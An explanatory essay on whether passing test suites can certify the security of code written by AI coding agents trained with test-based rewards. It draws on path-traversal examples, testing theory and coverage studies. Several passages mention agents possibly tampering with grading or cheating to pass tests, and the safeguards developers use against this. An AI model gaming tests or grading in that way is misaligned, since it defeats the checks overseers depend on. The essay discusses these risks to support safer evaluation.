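# Can passing tests certify the safety of code written by AI agents?

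## What does a test-suite reward record, and what would a certificate need?

A coding agent is an AI system, built on a large language model, that works on software largely by itself. It receives a request such as a bug report, reads and edits the project's files, runs commands, checks the results, and submits a change. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, gets a score for each one, and becomes more likely to make attempts like those that scored well. For code, the score usually comes from automatic tests, and an attempt typically earns 1 if the code passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

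Outside training, people rely on the same kind of test run to decide whether code is fit to use. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *AuraForge* that agents increasingly write more code than humans can review, so success tends to mean that the software runs and does what the user asked for. This does not establish that the code is safe, which for most software chiefly means secure. For example, no input may let a stranger read another user's files or run commands on the server. A security property is a requirement of this kind, that some harmful behaviour never occurs whatever an attacker does. Whether passing tests can certify such a property depends first on what a test is.

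### Tests, suites and oracles

Suppose a web application needs a function, `read_upload(name)`, that returns the contents of files in an uploads folder but never of files elsewhere. A programmer might write three unit tests for it, which are short programs that each run one piece of code on a chosen input and check the result.

```python
def test_existing_file():
    assert read_upload("report.txt") == b"quarterly figures"

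def test_missing_file():
    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError):
        read_upload("absent.txt")

def test_name_with_space():
    assert read_upload("my notes.txt") == b"draft"
```

Before the tests run, a setup step (omitted here) puts `report.txt` and `my notes.txt` in the folder. One test reads an existing file, another checks that a missing file raises Python's usual error, and the last reads a file with a space in its name, which carelessly written code can mishandle. Together they form a test suite, which the documentation of Python's *unittest*, a standard testing library, defines as a collection of test cases, other suites, or both.

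Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide every test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and an oracle, which decides whether the output is right. In the tests above, the oracle is the `assert` line or the expected error. They give the example of a function that checks for leap years. If it returns "false" for 1900, the oracle can approve that answer only if it already contains, from another source, the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, the right answers are much harder to obtain. Even a perfect oracle judges only the outputs that tests produce, so the three tests above don't show whether the code would handle a fourth file name correctly.

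### How a merged fix becomes a reward

Training requires many tasks that come with tests, and public software projects supply them. A programmer who fixes a bug on GitHub, the code-sharing site, usually submits a pull request, which is a proposed change, often with new tests, for the project's maintainers to review and merge. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turned such pull requests into exercises for AI systems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the method. The agent gets the project as it stood before the fix and the text of the bug report, but not the tests. Some tests, called "fail-to-pass", fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is applied. The rest, called "pass-to-pass", pass both before and after the fix, and catch changes that break something unrelated. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on this benchmark because, according to its *Why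 we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Developers still build training tasks in much the same way.

In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to build 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 code repositories. For each merged change, a model separates the fix from the tests, and the agent then writes a script that must report failure on the buggy code and success on the repaired code. Some worthless scripts meet that condition. One searched the source files for the expected lines and never ran the program, so Chen and colleagues added a second check, in which a language model rejects such scripts.

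This validation runs the tests on only two programs, the one before the human fix and the one after, and confirms that the tests can tell them apart. The human fix, known as the reference patch, must pass the suite. If that patch contains a security hole, the suite necessarily accepts at least one program with the hole, and the pipeline would discard any test that caught it. This happens in real projects. Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark, SusVibes, of 186 feature requests whose original human implementations introduced vulnerabilities.

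The agent works on the task in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent issues a command, sees the output, and repeats until it submits, after which a final test run determines the reward. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the usual rule, with a reward of 1 if the patch passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test and 0 otherwise. A patch that fails one test out of twenty therefore scores the same as an empty patch.

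Reinforcement learning uses these scores to change the model. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the agent makes several independent attempts at the same bug, and the training program tests each resulting patch and compares the rewards within the group. It then adjusts the model so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If every attempt in a group scores the same, the comparison gives the program no basis for an adjustment. The AI company Reflection reports over 100 million attempts in four weeks, across coding and other subjects, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Under a plain test-suite reward, the scoring provides only a single number for each attempt, with no information about how the code works or what else it might do.

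Reflection took more care over that number than the basic recipe requires. It graded each patch in a separate environment, so that the agent could not tamper with the grading, and had another model inspect passing patches for cheating. Its stated aim was tasks with "zero noise in their rewards", meaning among other things that only a true solution earns the reward. To get closer to this, it had a model list the requirements established by the request and the existing code, and check whether breaking each one would make a test fail. This is a demanding standard, but it covers only the requirements on the list. If the request is to "return the uploaded file with this name", and nothing in the project states that other files are off limits, that rule can easily be missing from the list, and so from the tests and the reward.

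### Two versions of read_upload

Here is the most obvious way to write the function.

```python
UPLOADS = "/srv/app/uploads"

def read_upload(name):
    path = os.path.join(UPLOADS, name)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

It joins the folder and the name into one path and opens the result. It passes all three tests, but it also lets anyone who controls `name` read any file that the application can read. In a path, `..` means "the folder above", so `read_upload("../settings.ini")` returns the application's settings, which may well include its database password. An attacker can also use an absolute path, one that starts from the top of the file system. According to the documentation of Python's *os.path*, `join` discards everything before an absolute path, so `read_upload("/etc/passwd")` opens the system's list of accounts.

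This flaw is called path traversal, and it is listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of types of software weakness. The catalogue entry, MITRE's *CWE-22*, rates the likelihood of exploitation as high and includes a Python example with the same misuse of `join`. It advises converting a path to its final, unambiguous form before checking it. A second version of the code does this.

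```python
def read_upload(name):
    root = os.path.realpath(UPLOADS)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([root, path]) != root:
        raise FileNotFoundError(name)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

`realpath` follows every `..` and every symbolic link (a file that points to another file) to find where the path leads. `commonpath` then finds the deepest folder that contains both the result and the uploads folder. If that is not the uploads folder, the file lies outside it and the function rejects it. Checking only that the path begins with `/srv/app/uploads` would let through `/srv/app/uploads-old/`, which is a different folder. The Python documentation warns that this kind of character-by-character comparison is not secure.

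The second version also passes all three tests, because it returns the same bytes for the two existing files and raises the same error for the missing one. If `read_upload` were a training task with this suite, both programs would earn a reward of 1, so the reward would not distinguish between them.

### False accepts and false rejects

A suite can go wrong in two directions.

| | The suite passes the code | The suite fails the code |
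|---|---|---|
| The code is correct and secure | Correct accept | False reject |
| The code is wrong or insecure | False accept | Correct reject |

The first version of `read_upload` is a false accept. For a false reject, OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The bug report was about the library ignoring one of its options, but the hidden test required a warning with particular wording. The maintainers had chosen that wording in a discussion the agent could not see, so a correct fix would almost certainly fail. OpenAI's reviewers flagged 61.1% of the SWE-bench tasks they examined for tests that might reject valid solutions, though an objection from any one of three reviewers was enough to flag a task. Both kinds of error also appear in the later benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. In its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI judged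 about 30% of the tasks broken, some because the tests were too strict and some because they were too thin.

Research papers use the term "false positive" for opposite errors. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, it means a wrong solution that passes, because a pass is the positive result. Wang and colleagues use it for a secure solution that the tests reject, because they treat an alarm as the positive result, as in a test for a disease. Writing on software testing often follows this second convention. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) counts a test that rightly fails as a true positive, and *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) describes a failure misreported as a pass as a false negative. When Wang and colleagues report that their method cut the false-positive rate by 83.23%,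 they mean that the tests reject fewer secure programs. A reader using the Qwen Team's definition would wrongly conclude that far fewer insecure programs pass.

### Three claims that a pass might support

People who say that code "passed its tests" may have any of three claims in mind, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that these examples behaved as expected. A pass is almost enough to establish this, provided that the test run was genuine and the oracle was correct. For `read_upload`, the claim is that three particular names gave three particular results.

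A stronger claim is that the code is probably reliable in ordinary use. This claim generalizes from a sample, so it also assumes that the test inputs resemble what users will send. Three names are a small sample, but a team could replay ten thousand real requests from the server's logs. If all of them worked, that would be decent evidence that most of tomorrow's requests will work too.

Only the claim that no attacker can make the forbidden thing happen certifies a security property. This is a different kind of claim because it covers every string that anyone could pass as `name`, and one counterexample refutes it. How often an input appears in ordinary use hardly matters. Honest users may never type `../settings.ini`, so all ten thousand logged requests could succeed on the insecure version, but an attacker who knows the trick needs only one request.

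Adding an attack to the suite catches some insecure code, but not all of it. Suppose the team writes a fourth test, which sends `../settings.ini` and expects the missing-file error. The insecure version now fails. But MITRE's entry also describes a faulty repair that deletes only the first `../` from the input. With that repair, `../settings.ini` becomes `settings.ini`, which does not exist in the uploads folder, so all four tests pass. An attacker can still send `../../settings.ini`. The filter removes one `../`, and the function returns the settings file.

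### What a certificate must name

Certifying a security property means justifying the claim that it holds for every input and every attacker within a stated scope. A certificate must therefore specify the property, the attacker, the scope, and the evidence. For the second version of `read_upload`, it might read as follows.

- Property: the function never returns the contents of a file that lies outside the uploads folder.
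- Attacker: anyone who can choose `name`, but who cannot create or change files on the server.
- Scope: this function on a Linux server, assuming that Python's path functions and the operating system behave as documented.
- Evidence: an argument from the code. The function opens only a path that it has already resolved and found to be inside the folder, and this is true for any string at all.

The evidence here is an argument about the program, which can be made without running the code on a list of inputs. The closest approach in the training literature is that of Wang and colleagues, who begin each security test suite by writing down an effect that must always hold, the different routes an attack could take, and the attacker's capabilities and objectives. That covers much of what a certificate must name, but the evidence is still a set of tests, so Wang and colleagues treat a pass as evidence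 within the scope of those tests, not as a guarantee of security.

The line about the attacker matters because the same code can be safe against one attacker and unsafe against another. Suppose the attacker also has an account on the server and can write to the uploads folder. The function checks the path and opens the file in two separate steps. Between those steps, the attacker can replace a harmless file with a symbolic link to `/srv/app/settings.ini`, and the function will follow the link and return the settings. The unchanged code still passes every test, but the certificate is false against this attacker.

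## What can a finite number of passing tests establish?

A failing test is much stronger evidence about a security property than a passing one. A single file name that makes `read_upload` return the settings file refutes the claim that the function never returns a file from outside the uploads folder, but a thousand passing tests with different names confirm the claim only for those names. Extending it to untested names requires some reason to think the function will handle them the same way.

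### Trying every input

Testing every possible input would close the gap, but it can take far too long. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the example of a computer at his university that could multiply two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, or about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones a program would use. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

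People usually quote this remark without its context. Dijkstra was discussing a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. He took the 10,000 years as a reason to look inside the mechanism.

Modern hardware can test every pair in his example. At a billion multiplications per second, one processor would take about seven months, and a thousand processors would take five hours. But `read_upload` accepts text, and the number of possible texts multiplies with each added character, so faster hardware doesn't make it practical to test them all. There are about 4.6 × 10^29 names of exactly 15 printable characters, the length of `../settings.ini`, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 15 trillion years.

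### When would a pass amount to proof?

If nobody can run every test, a well-chosen few might be enough. To define "well-chosen", *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) sets two conditions for a criterion, which is a rule for deciding which sets of tests count as thorough.

- Reliability: all the test sets that meet the criterion give the same verdict on the program. Either they all pass or they all fail.
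- Validity: if the program contains an error, at least one test set that meets the criterion reveals it.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing one test set that meets it proves that the program contains no error. If the program did contain an error, some test set that meets the criterion would fail, because the criterion is valid, and every other such set would fail too, because it is reliable.

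It is hard to find a criterion that meets both conditions. For the insecure version of `read_upload`, the criterion "three names that an honest user might send" is reliable, because every such set passes, but it isn't valid, because no such set reveals the path traversal. The criterion "at least one name that leads to a real file outside the folder" is both valid and reliable for this version, since any such name exposes the flaw. If a programmer then adds the faulty repair that deletes only the first `../`, the same criterion stops being reliable, because a set containing `../settings.ini` passes and a set containing `../../settings.ini` fails. Whether the criterion is good enough therefore depends on the code, and in particular on the bug.

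*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, reports a result that every test criterion is reliable, valid or both for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that no qualifying test set reveals, so all the sets pass and the criterion is reliable. Meeting one condition is therefore trivial, but to know that a criterion meets both, a tester would already have to know whether the program has errors that the tests miss.

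Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, showed that no general method gets around this. Howden calls a set of tests reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect, which combines the two conditions above. Every program has a finite reliable set, because one failing input is enough if the program is wrong, and any set is reliable if the program is right. However, Howden proved that no procedure can produce a reliable set for every program it receives.

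A standard argument from the theory of computation shows why. For any program M, we can write a second program that accepts a number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 0 if M is still running and 1 if it has finished. If the specification requires the second program to return 0 for every n, that program is correct exactly when M runs forever. If some procedure could supply a reliable finite test set for every such program, we could run those tests to learn whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs, so no procedure can supply all the test sets either.

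Howden's theorem is about all programs at once, so it doesn't rule out that a person could find and justify a small set of tests for a particular program or a restricted kind of program.

### Properties that one run can refute

Violations of some security requirements are hard to observe, so even a failing test can be hard to produce. Researchers classify requirements by what it takes to show that a program violates them.

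Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe an execution of a program as an endless sequence of states, in which a program that finishes simply repeats its last state. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its possible executions belong to the set. They call P a safety property if it meets the following condition, where σ is an execution and σᵢ is its first i states:

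> If σ is not in P, then for some i, σᵢ followed by any continuation is also not in P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. "Safety" is a technical term here that covers many requirements unrelated to danger, such as serving customers in the order they arrived.

The rule for `read_upload` is a safety property in this sense. Once the function has returned the contents of `/srv/app/settings.ini` to a stranger, nothing the program does later can undo the violation. A recording of that one run, up to that moment, is enough to show that the code breaks the rule.

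Alpern and Schneider contrast this with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as "every download request eventually gets an answer". No finite run can refute this requirement, because the answer might still come. In practice testers set a time limit, but a test that fails after five seconds checks a different requirement, "every request gets an answer within five seconds", which is a safety property.

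### Leaks that appear only when runs are compared

Some of the most important security requirements do not fit this scheme. The function below checks whether a visitor has sent the right secret token.

```python
def token_matches(guess, secret):
    if len(guess) != len(secret):
        return False
    for g, s in zip(guess, secret):
        if g != s:
            return False
    return True
```

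A token check that compares characters in order and stops at the first wrong one always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more of the leading characters are right. An attacker who can measure the response time can find the token one character at a time. If the token has 16 characters, each one of 16 symbols, blind guessing may take up to 1.8 × 10^19 attempts. With the timing, 256 guesses are enough, plus repeats to average out measurement noise.

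No single run shows this flaw. Rejecting a wrong guess in 1.3 milliseconds is acceptable on its own. The leak appears only when two runs use the same wrong guess but different secrets, and the rejections take different times.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, built a theory of such requirements. Their main example is noninterference, the rule that what privileged users do has no effect on what ordinary users can observe. Whether one execution is acceptable under this rule depends on which other executions the system allows. So the requirement is a condition on the whole set of a program's executions, and Clarkson and Schneider call any such condition a hyperproperty. (Taken strictly, noninterference would forbid `token_matches` altogether, because even the answer "no" reveals something about the secret. A workable rule for a token checker is that a visitor learns nothing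 beyond the answer.)

Clarkson and Schneider then classify hyperproperties by how many runs it takes to refute them. If two finite runs are always enough, the requirement belongs to a class called 2-safety. The timing rule belongs to this class if we treat running time as a fixed part of each run. Other requirements can take more runs to refute. Suppose a system splits a secret into k pieces, and anyone who holds all k can rebuild it. It may take k runs to refute the rule that the system must never give out all k pieces, counting across all its runs.

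For some requirements, no finite collection of runs is enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of requiring that the average response time, taken over all possible executions, stay under one second. However many slow runs a tester collects, the system might have enough fast ones to bring the average down. The same is true of some secrecy rules, which require that for any two executions there exists another that combines the secret inputs of one with the publicly visible events of the other. If testers have never seen that third execution, it may exist but not have come up yet.

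In practice, one can check a 2-safety requirement by combining two copies of the program into a single larger program and stating the requirement as a safety property of the combination. A test can do the same by calling `token_matches` with two different secrets and comparing the times, but somebody has to write that test on purpose. An ordinary test checks one result against one expected value, and an example from Clarkson and Schneider shows how such a test can miss a leak. In their example, a system returns 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system meets the rule that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. Suppose a second system replaces it and always returns the secret bit. The first system could have given any of the second system's outputs, so a test that checks each output against the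 list of permitted values will pass, even though the second system leaks the secret every time.

### What n clean runs show about ordinary use

People who rely on tests often want assurance that failures are rare, which is a lower standard than proof. Statistics can provide this assurance under certain conditions.

Suppose that each test input is an independent random draw from the requests that users really send, and that the program fails on a fraction p of those requests. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which the chance of a clean run is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

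p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 69 passing tests, 0.05^(1/69) is about 0.958, so the bound is about 4.2%. Even under ideal conditions, a program that passes all 69 tests could still fail on one request in 24.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 69 | 4.2% |
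| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2,995,731 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The three tests of `read_upload` would show almost nothing, even if they were a random sample. The ten thousand logged requests would be fairly good evidence about ordinary use. But supporting a claim of a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, and even a low failure rate can mean many failures. A service that handles ten million requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail about ten times a day.

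### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Engineers met this limit decades ago in aircraft and nuclear plants, where the targets are much stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take over a million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

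Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. One is to fix bugs as they are found and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Later bugs are harder to find because they cause fewer failures. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

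The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare enough, one would have to test for them directly, which would again take a million years.

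Butler and Finelli allow an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough for the same target. Such systems are uncommon, though, and the tester must still check whether each answer was right.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using a different kind of statistics, which updates an observer's prior beliefs with evidence. They derive that, if the observer starts with no particular opinion and the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another million without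 one is about 0.1%.

An observer could start with more confidence, perhaps because the developers used good methods. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much initial confidence the observer would need to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has an even chance of running a million more without one. In their example, the observer must have put that chance at nearly 46% before seeing any tests, so practically all of the final confidence comes from the prior belief.

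Computing has become much cheaper since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster machines make far longer test runs feasible. But they point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the oracle and the software that runs the tests are trustworthy. Even a billion passes are weak evidence if the oracle would have approved a wrong answer. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the evidence that can be collected about it.

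### Why the bound does not cover attacks

Ordinary software rarely needs the reliability of an aircraft, so a bound of one in a million would be enough for most purposes. Security has a more basic problem that longer testing can't solve. The p in the formula adds up the inputs on which the program fails, weighting each by how often users send it, but an attacker chooses a different weighting. A name like `../settings.ini` that honest users send once in a billion requests adds almost nothing to p, but an attacker can send it every time.

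Littlewood and Strigini, writing about reliability in general rather than attacks, argue that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers have no method for converting a figure from one environment into a figure for another. An attacker creates about the most unfavorable environment possible, because attackers look for failures. Replaying past attacks doesn't solve this, since attackers try something else when the old attacks stop working.

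Drawing the test inputs from some other distribution does not help much either. Zhu and colleagues distinguish random testing that imitates real use from random testing that follows any other pattern, such as giving every possible input the same chance. Suppose a team tests the insecure `read_upload` with a million random names of 15 printable characters. About one of them will begin with `../`, and its other 12 characters will almost certainly not lead to a real file, so the function will correctly raise the missing-file error and the test will pass. The same caution applies to estimates of remaining risk based on fuzzing, which is automatic testing on huge numbers of generated inputs, because those estimates apply to the inputs that the fuzzer tends to generate.

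The test suites used to reward coding agents don't even meet the conditions for a bound on ordinary failures. Programmers choose the tests, writing one for a bug they have just fixed and a few for cases that came to mind, and 69 tests from one programmer may all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Rerunning the suite adds no evidence if the program behaves the same way each time. And if an agent edits its code after a failure, earlier passes are no longer evidence about the current code. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

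Chosen tests can still be more effective than random ones. A tester who knows about path traversal can expose the insecure version with one well-chosen name, where a million random names would fail. But the strength of the evidence from passing chosen tests depends on how well the tester anticipates the flaws the code might have, and one can't calculate that from the number of tests.

### When a finite suite is enough

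If a function accepts only finitely many inputs, testing can sometimes prove it correct by running them all. Suppose a web application uses this function to decide who may read a file.

```python
def may_read(role, is_owner, is_public):
    return role == "admin" or is_owner or is_public
```

If there are four roles, there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible calls. A suite that makes all 16 and compares each result with the intended policy establishes that the function follows the policy. Exhaustive testing can also be practical for much larger input sets. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which take 72 minutes to test at a million tests per second. Testing every 64-bit input at the same rate would take about 585,000 years.

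The proof holds only if the function's result depends on nothing except its three arguments. If the function also read a clock, a database or a settings file, those values would be inputs too, and 16 calls would no longer cover every case. The tests must also contain the right policy, and no other part of the program may call the function with a role that is not on the list. The proof covers only `may_read`, so it would remain true even if the programmer had forgotten to call `may_read` before opening the file.

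A finite test suite can prove a program correct on infinitely many inputs if we already know what kind of program it is. Suppose the correct price of an order is a polynomial of degree at most two in the number of items, and the code also computes a polynomial of this kind. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most two values, so passing tests for three different numbers of items prove that the code is right for every number of items. The proof depends on knowing that the code computes such a polynomial. One extra line that sets the price to zero for an order of 7,919 items would break that assumption, and the three tests would almost certainly still pass. Backdoors and many accidental security flaws are exceptions of this sort.

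Knowledge of how a program works can also reduce the number of cases that need testing. Dijkstra, in *On the reliability of programs*, describes studying the internal structure of a mechanism until one is convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, made this idea more precise. A revealing subdomain is a group of inputs for which, if the program mishandles one, it mishandles them all. If a tester can divide all the inputs into such groups, one test per group is enough.

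For the version of `read_upload` with the path check, "names that lead outside the folder" looks like such a group. The function resolves every name in the same way, and every name in the group reaches the line that raises the missing-file error. One test with `../settings.ini` could then stand for all of them. The faulty repair treats `../settings.ini` and `../../settings.ini` differently, although both lead outside the folder, so there the group is not revealing. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell the two versions apart after that one test passes. The difference is visible in the code, and a person who reads it, or a tool that checks a formal proof about it, has to supply the argument that the names belong together. The test then checks that the library functions behave on a real machine as the argument assumes.

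Even that grouping depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can swap in a symbolic link after the code runs its check but before it opens the file, the input includes the name, every change to the folder, and the exact moment of each change. A test that sends a name while nobody is changing the folder covers only one of those possibilities.

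## Does high code coverage mean that security flaws would be caught?

Judging whether one test can represent many inputs requires looking at the code. The most common way to automate this is to record which parts of the code run during the tests. The percentage that runs is called coverage, and many teams set a target for it.

Such a target is an example of an adequacy criterion, which is a set of goals for a test suite, such as "run every line". *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) defines a suite's adequacy as the degree to which it meets the goals. A tool can measure this without information about where the bugs are, which makes coverage far more practical than the ideal criteria of Goodenough and Gerhart. However, a suite can meet every goal and still miss a bug.

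### Lines, branches and conditions

Suppose the web application applies its access rule just before it calls `read_upload`.

```python
def download(role, is_owner, is_public, name):
    if role == "admin" or is_owner or is_public:
        return read_upload(name)
    raise PermissionError(name)
```

The function body has three statements. If the only test is an administrator downloading someone else's private file, the `if` and the `return` run but the `raise` does not, so statement coverage is 2/3, or 67%. Branch coverage is the share of possible directions at each decision that the tests exercise. This test exercises one of the two directions at the `if`, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test in which a stranger requests a private file and gets an error brings both figures to 100%.

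These two tests would still pass if the programmer had typed `is_owner and is_public` by mistake, which would lock owners out of their private files. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here.

| Administrator | Owner | Public file | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Refuse |
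| Yes | No | No | Allow |
| No | Yes | No | Allow |
| No | No | Yes | Allow |

Each "allow" row differs from the "refuse" row in one condition, and the outcome changes with it. The test with the owner exposes the mistaken `and`. MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2^n, or 8 here.

Suppose the company also bars suspended accounts from downloading anything, but the programmer forgot this rule. A suspended user can still download files, yet the four tests score 100% on all three coverage measures because the code contains no suspension check for them to cover.

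### A missing check has no line to cover

The insecure version of `read_upload` has the same problem. Its body has three statements and no branches, and the test that reads `report.txt` runs all three. The secure version has six statements, including an `if` that rejects names leading outside the uploads folder. None of the three original tests sends such a name, so the `raise` under that `if` never runs. This leaves statement coverage at 5/6, or 83%, and branch coverage at 50%. The same tests therefore produce higher coverage for the insecure version than for the secure one.

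In Goodenough and Gerhart's terms, "run every line" is a valid criterion for the insecure version, because some test sets that meet it include `../settings.ini` and expose the flaw. It is not reliable, because the three original tests also run every line, and they pass.

Full coverage of the secure version requires a test with a name that points outside the folder, and that test could catch the mistake if someone later deleted the check. Full coverage of the insecure version doesn't require such a test. The faulty repair, which strips the first `../` from the name, adds a line that runs on every call, so it also has 100% coverage.

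Software engineers call this a fault of omission, meaning that the program lacks code it needs. Many entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration describe such faults. A program with missing authorization (CWE-862) never checks whether a user is allowed to do something, and one with missing authentication for a critical function (CWE-306) never checks who the user is. Improper input validation (CWE-20) includes failing to check input at all. SQL injection (CWE-89) usually happens because a program puts a user's text into a database command without first making it harmless.

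Other security flaws are in a specific line of code, but a test can run that line without detecting the flaw. For example, a test of the login page may well run a line that contains a hardcoded password (CWE-798), and the test will still pass because the login works. Coverage measures only whether code ran, so a test suite with no assertions can reach 100%.

### Do suites with more coverage find more bugs?

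Coverage might still be a useful indicator if suites with high coverage tended to be good at finding bugs. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five large Java programs. They made 31,000 smaller suites by drawing tests at random from each program's suite, with 1,000 suites at each of several sizes, ranging from 3 tests to 3,000 where the program had enough. They then measured each suite's coverage and counted how many mutants (copies of the program with one small deliberate change) it caught.

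Larger test suites have more coverage and also catch more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes examined whether coverage matters apart from size. They measured the correlation between suites' coverage and the number of mutants they caught, where 1 means that both rank the suites in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. When they ignored size, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95. When they compared only suites of the same size, it always fell, though by very different amounts. It dropped to about zero for the date library Joda Time, but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better than statement coverage at predicting which suites would catch more mutants.

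The experiment is good evidence against using a coverage percentage to judge how good a test suite is. It is weaker evidence about flaws that every test misses. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant that survived a program's full suite behaved just like the original, and excluded it. This removed up to 35% of a program's mutants, and suites were not penalized for missing any real errors among them. The sampled suites also rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found a stronger relationship between coverage and effectiveness.

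Chen and colleagues object to holding size fixed. Developers don't set out to write exactly 30 tests or pick tests at random, and they can merge ten tests into one without changing what the suite checks. Size and coverage also rise together, so fixing size removes much of the variation in coverage, and the remaining correlation is bound to be weaker. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that coverage is useless as a guide to writing tests.

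Chen and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to the choice a developer faces. They took 231 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection from Java projects, together with the developers' tests. For each bug, they built suites by adding a test only if it ran code that the earlier tests had not, and compared these with random suites of the same size. The suites chosen for coverage were more likely to catch the bug, but this advantage ends once the tests cover all the code they can reach. When the researchers started with a suite that caught a bug and removed tests while preserving its coverage, the smaller suite often missed the bug.

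Coverage is a better guide than chance to whether a test suite will catch a real bug, but one suite can catch a bug that another with equal coverage misses. Every bug in the experiment had at least one test that exposed it, so the data exclude flaws that nobody had thought to test for.

### Coverage and fuzzing

Evidence from fuzzers is more relevant to security because many of the bugs they find are memory errors, which attackers can sometimes use to take over a program. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested 10 fuzzers on 24 C programs, running each fuzzer on each program 20 times for 23 hours at a time. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which deduplication reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

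Böhme and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.91 between coverage and the number of bugs found within a fuzzing run. Part of this is automatic, since both totals can only rise during a run. When they ranked fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, the two rankings agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

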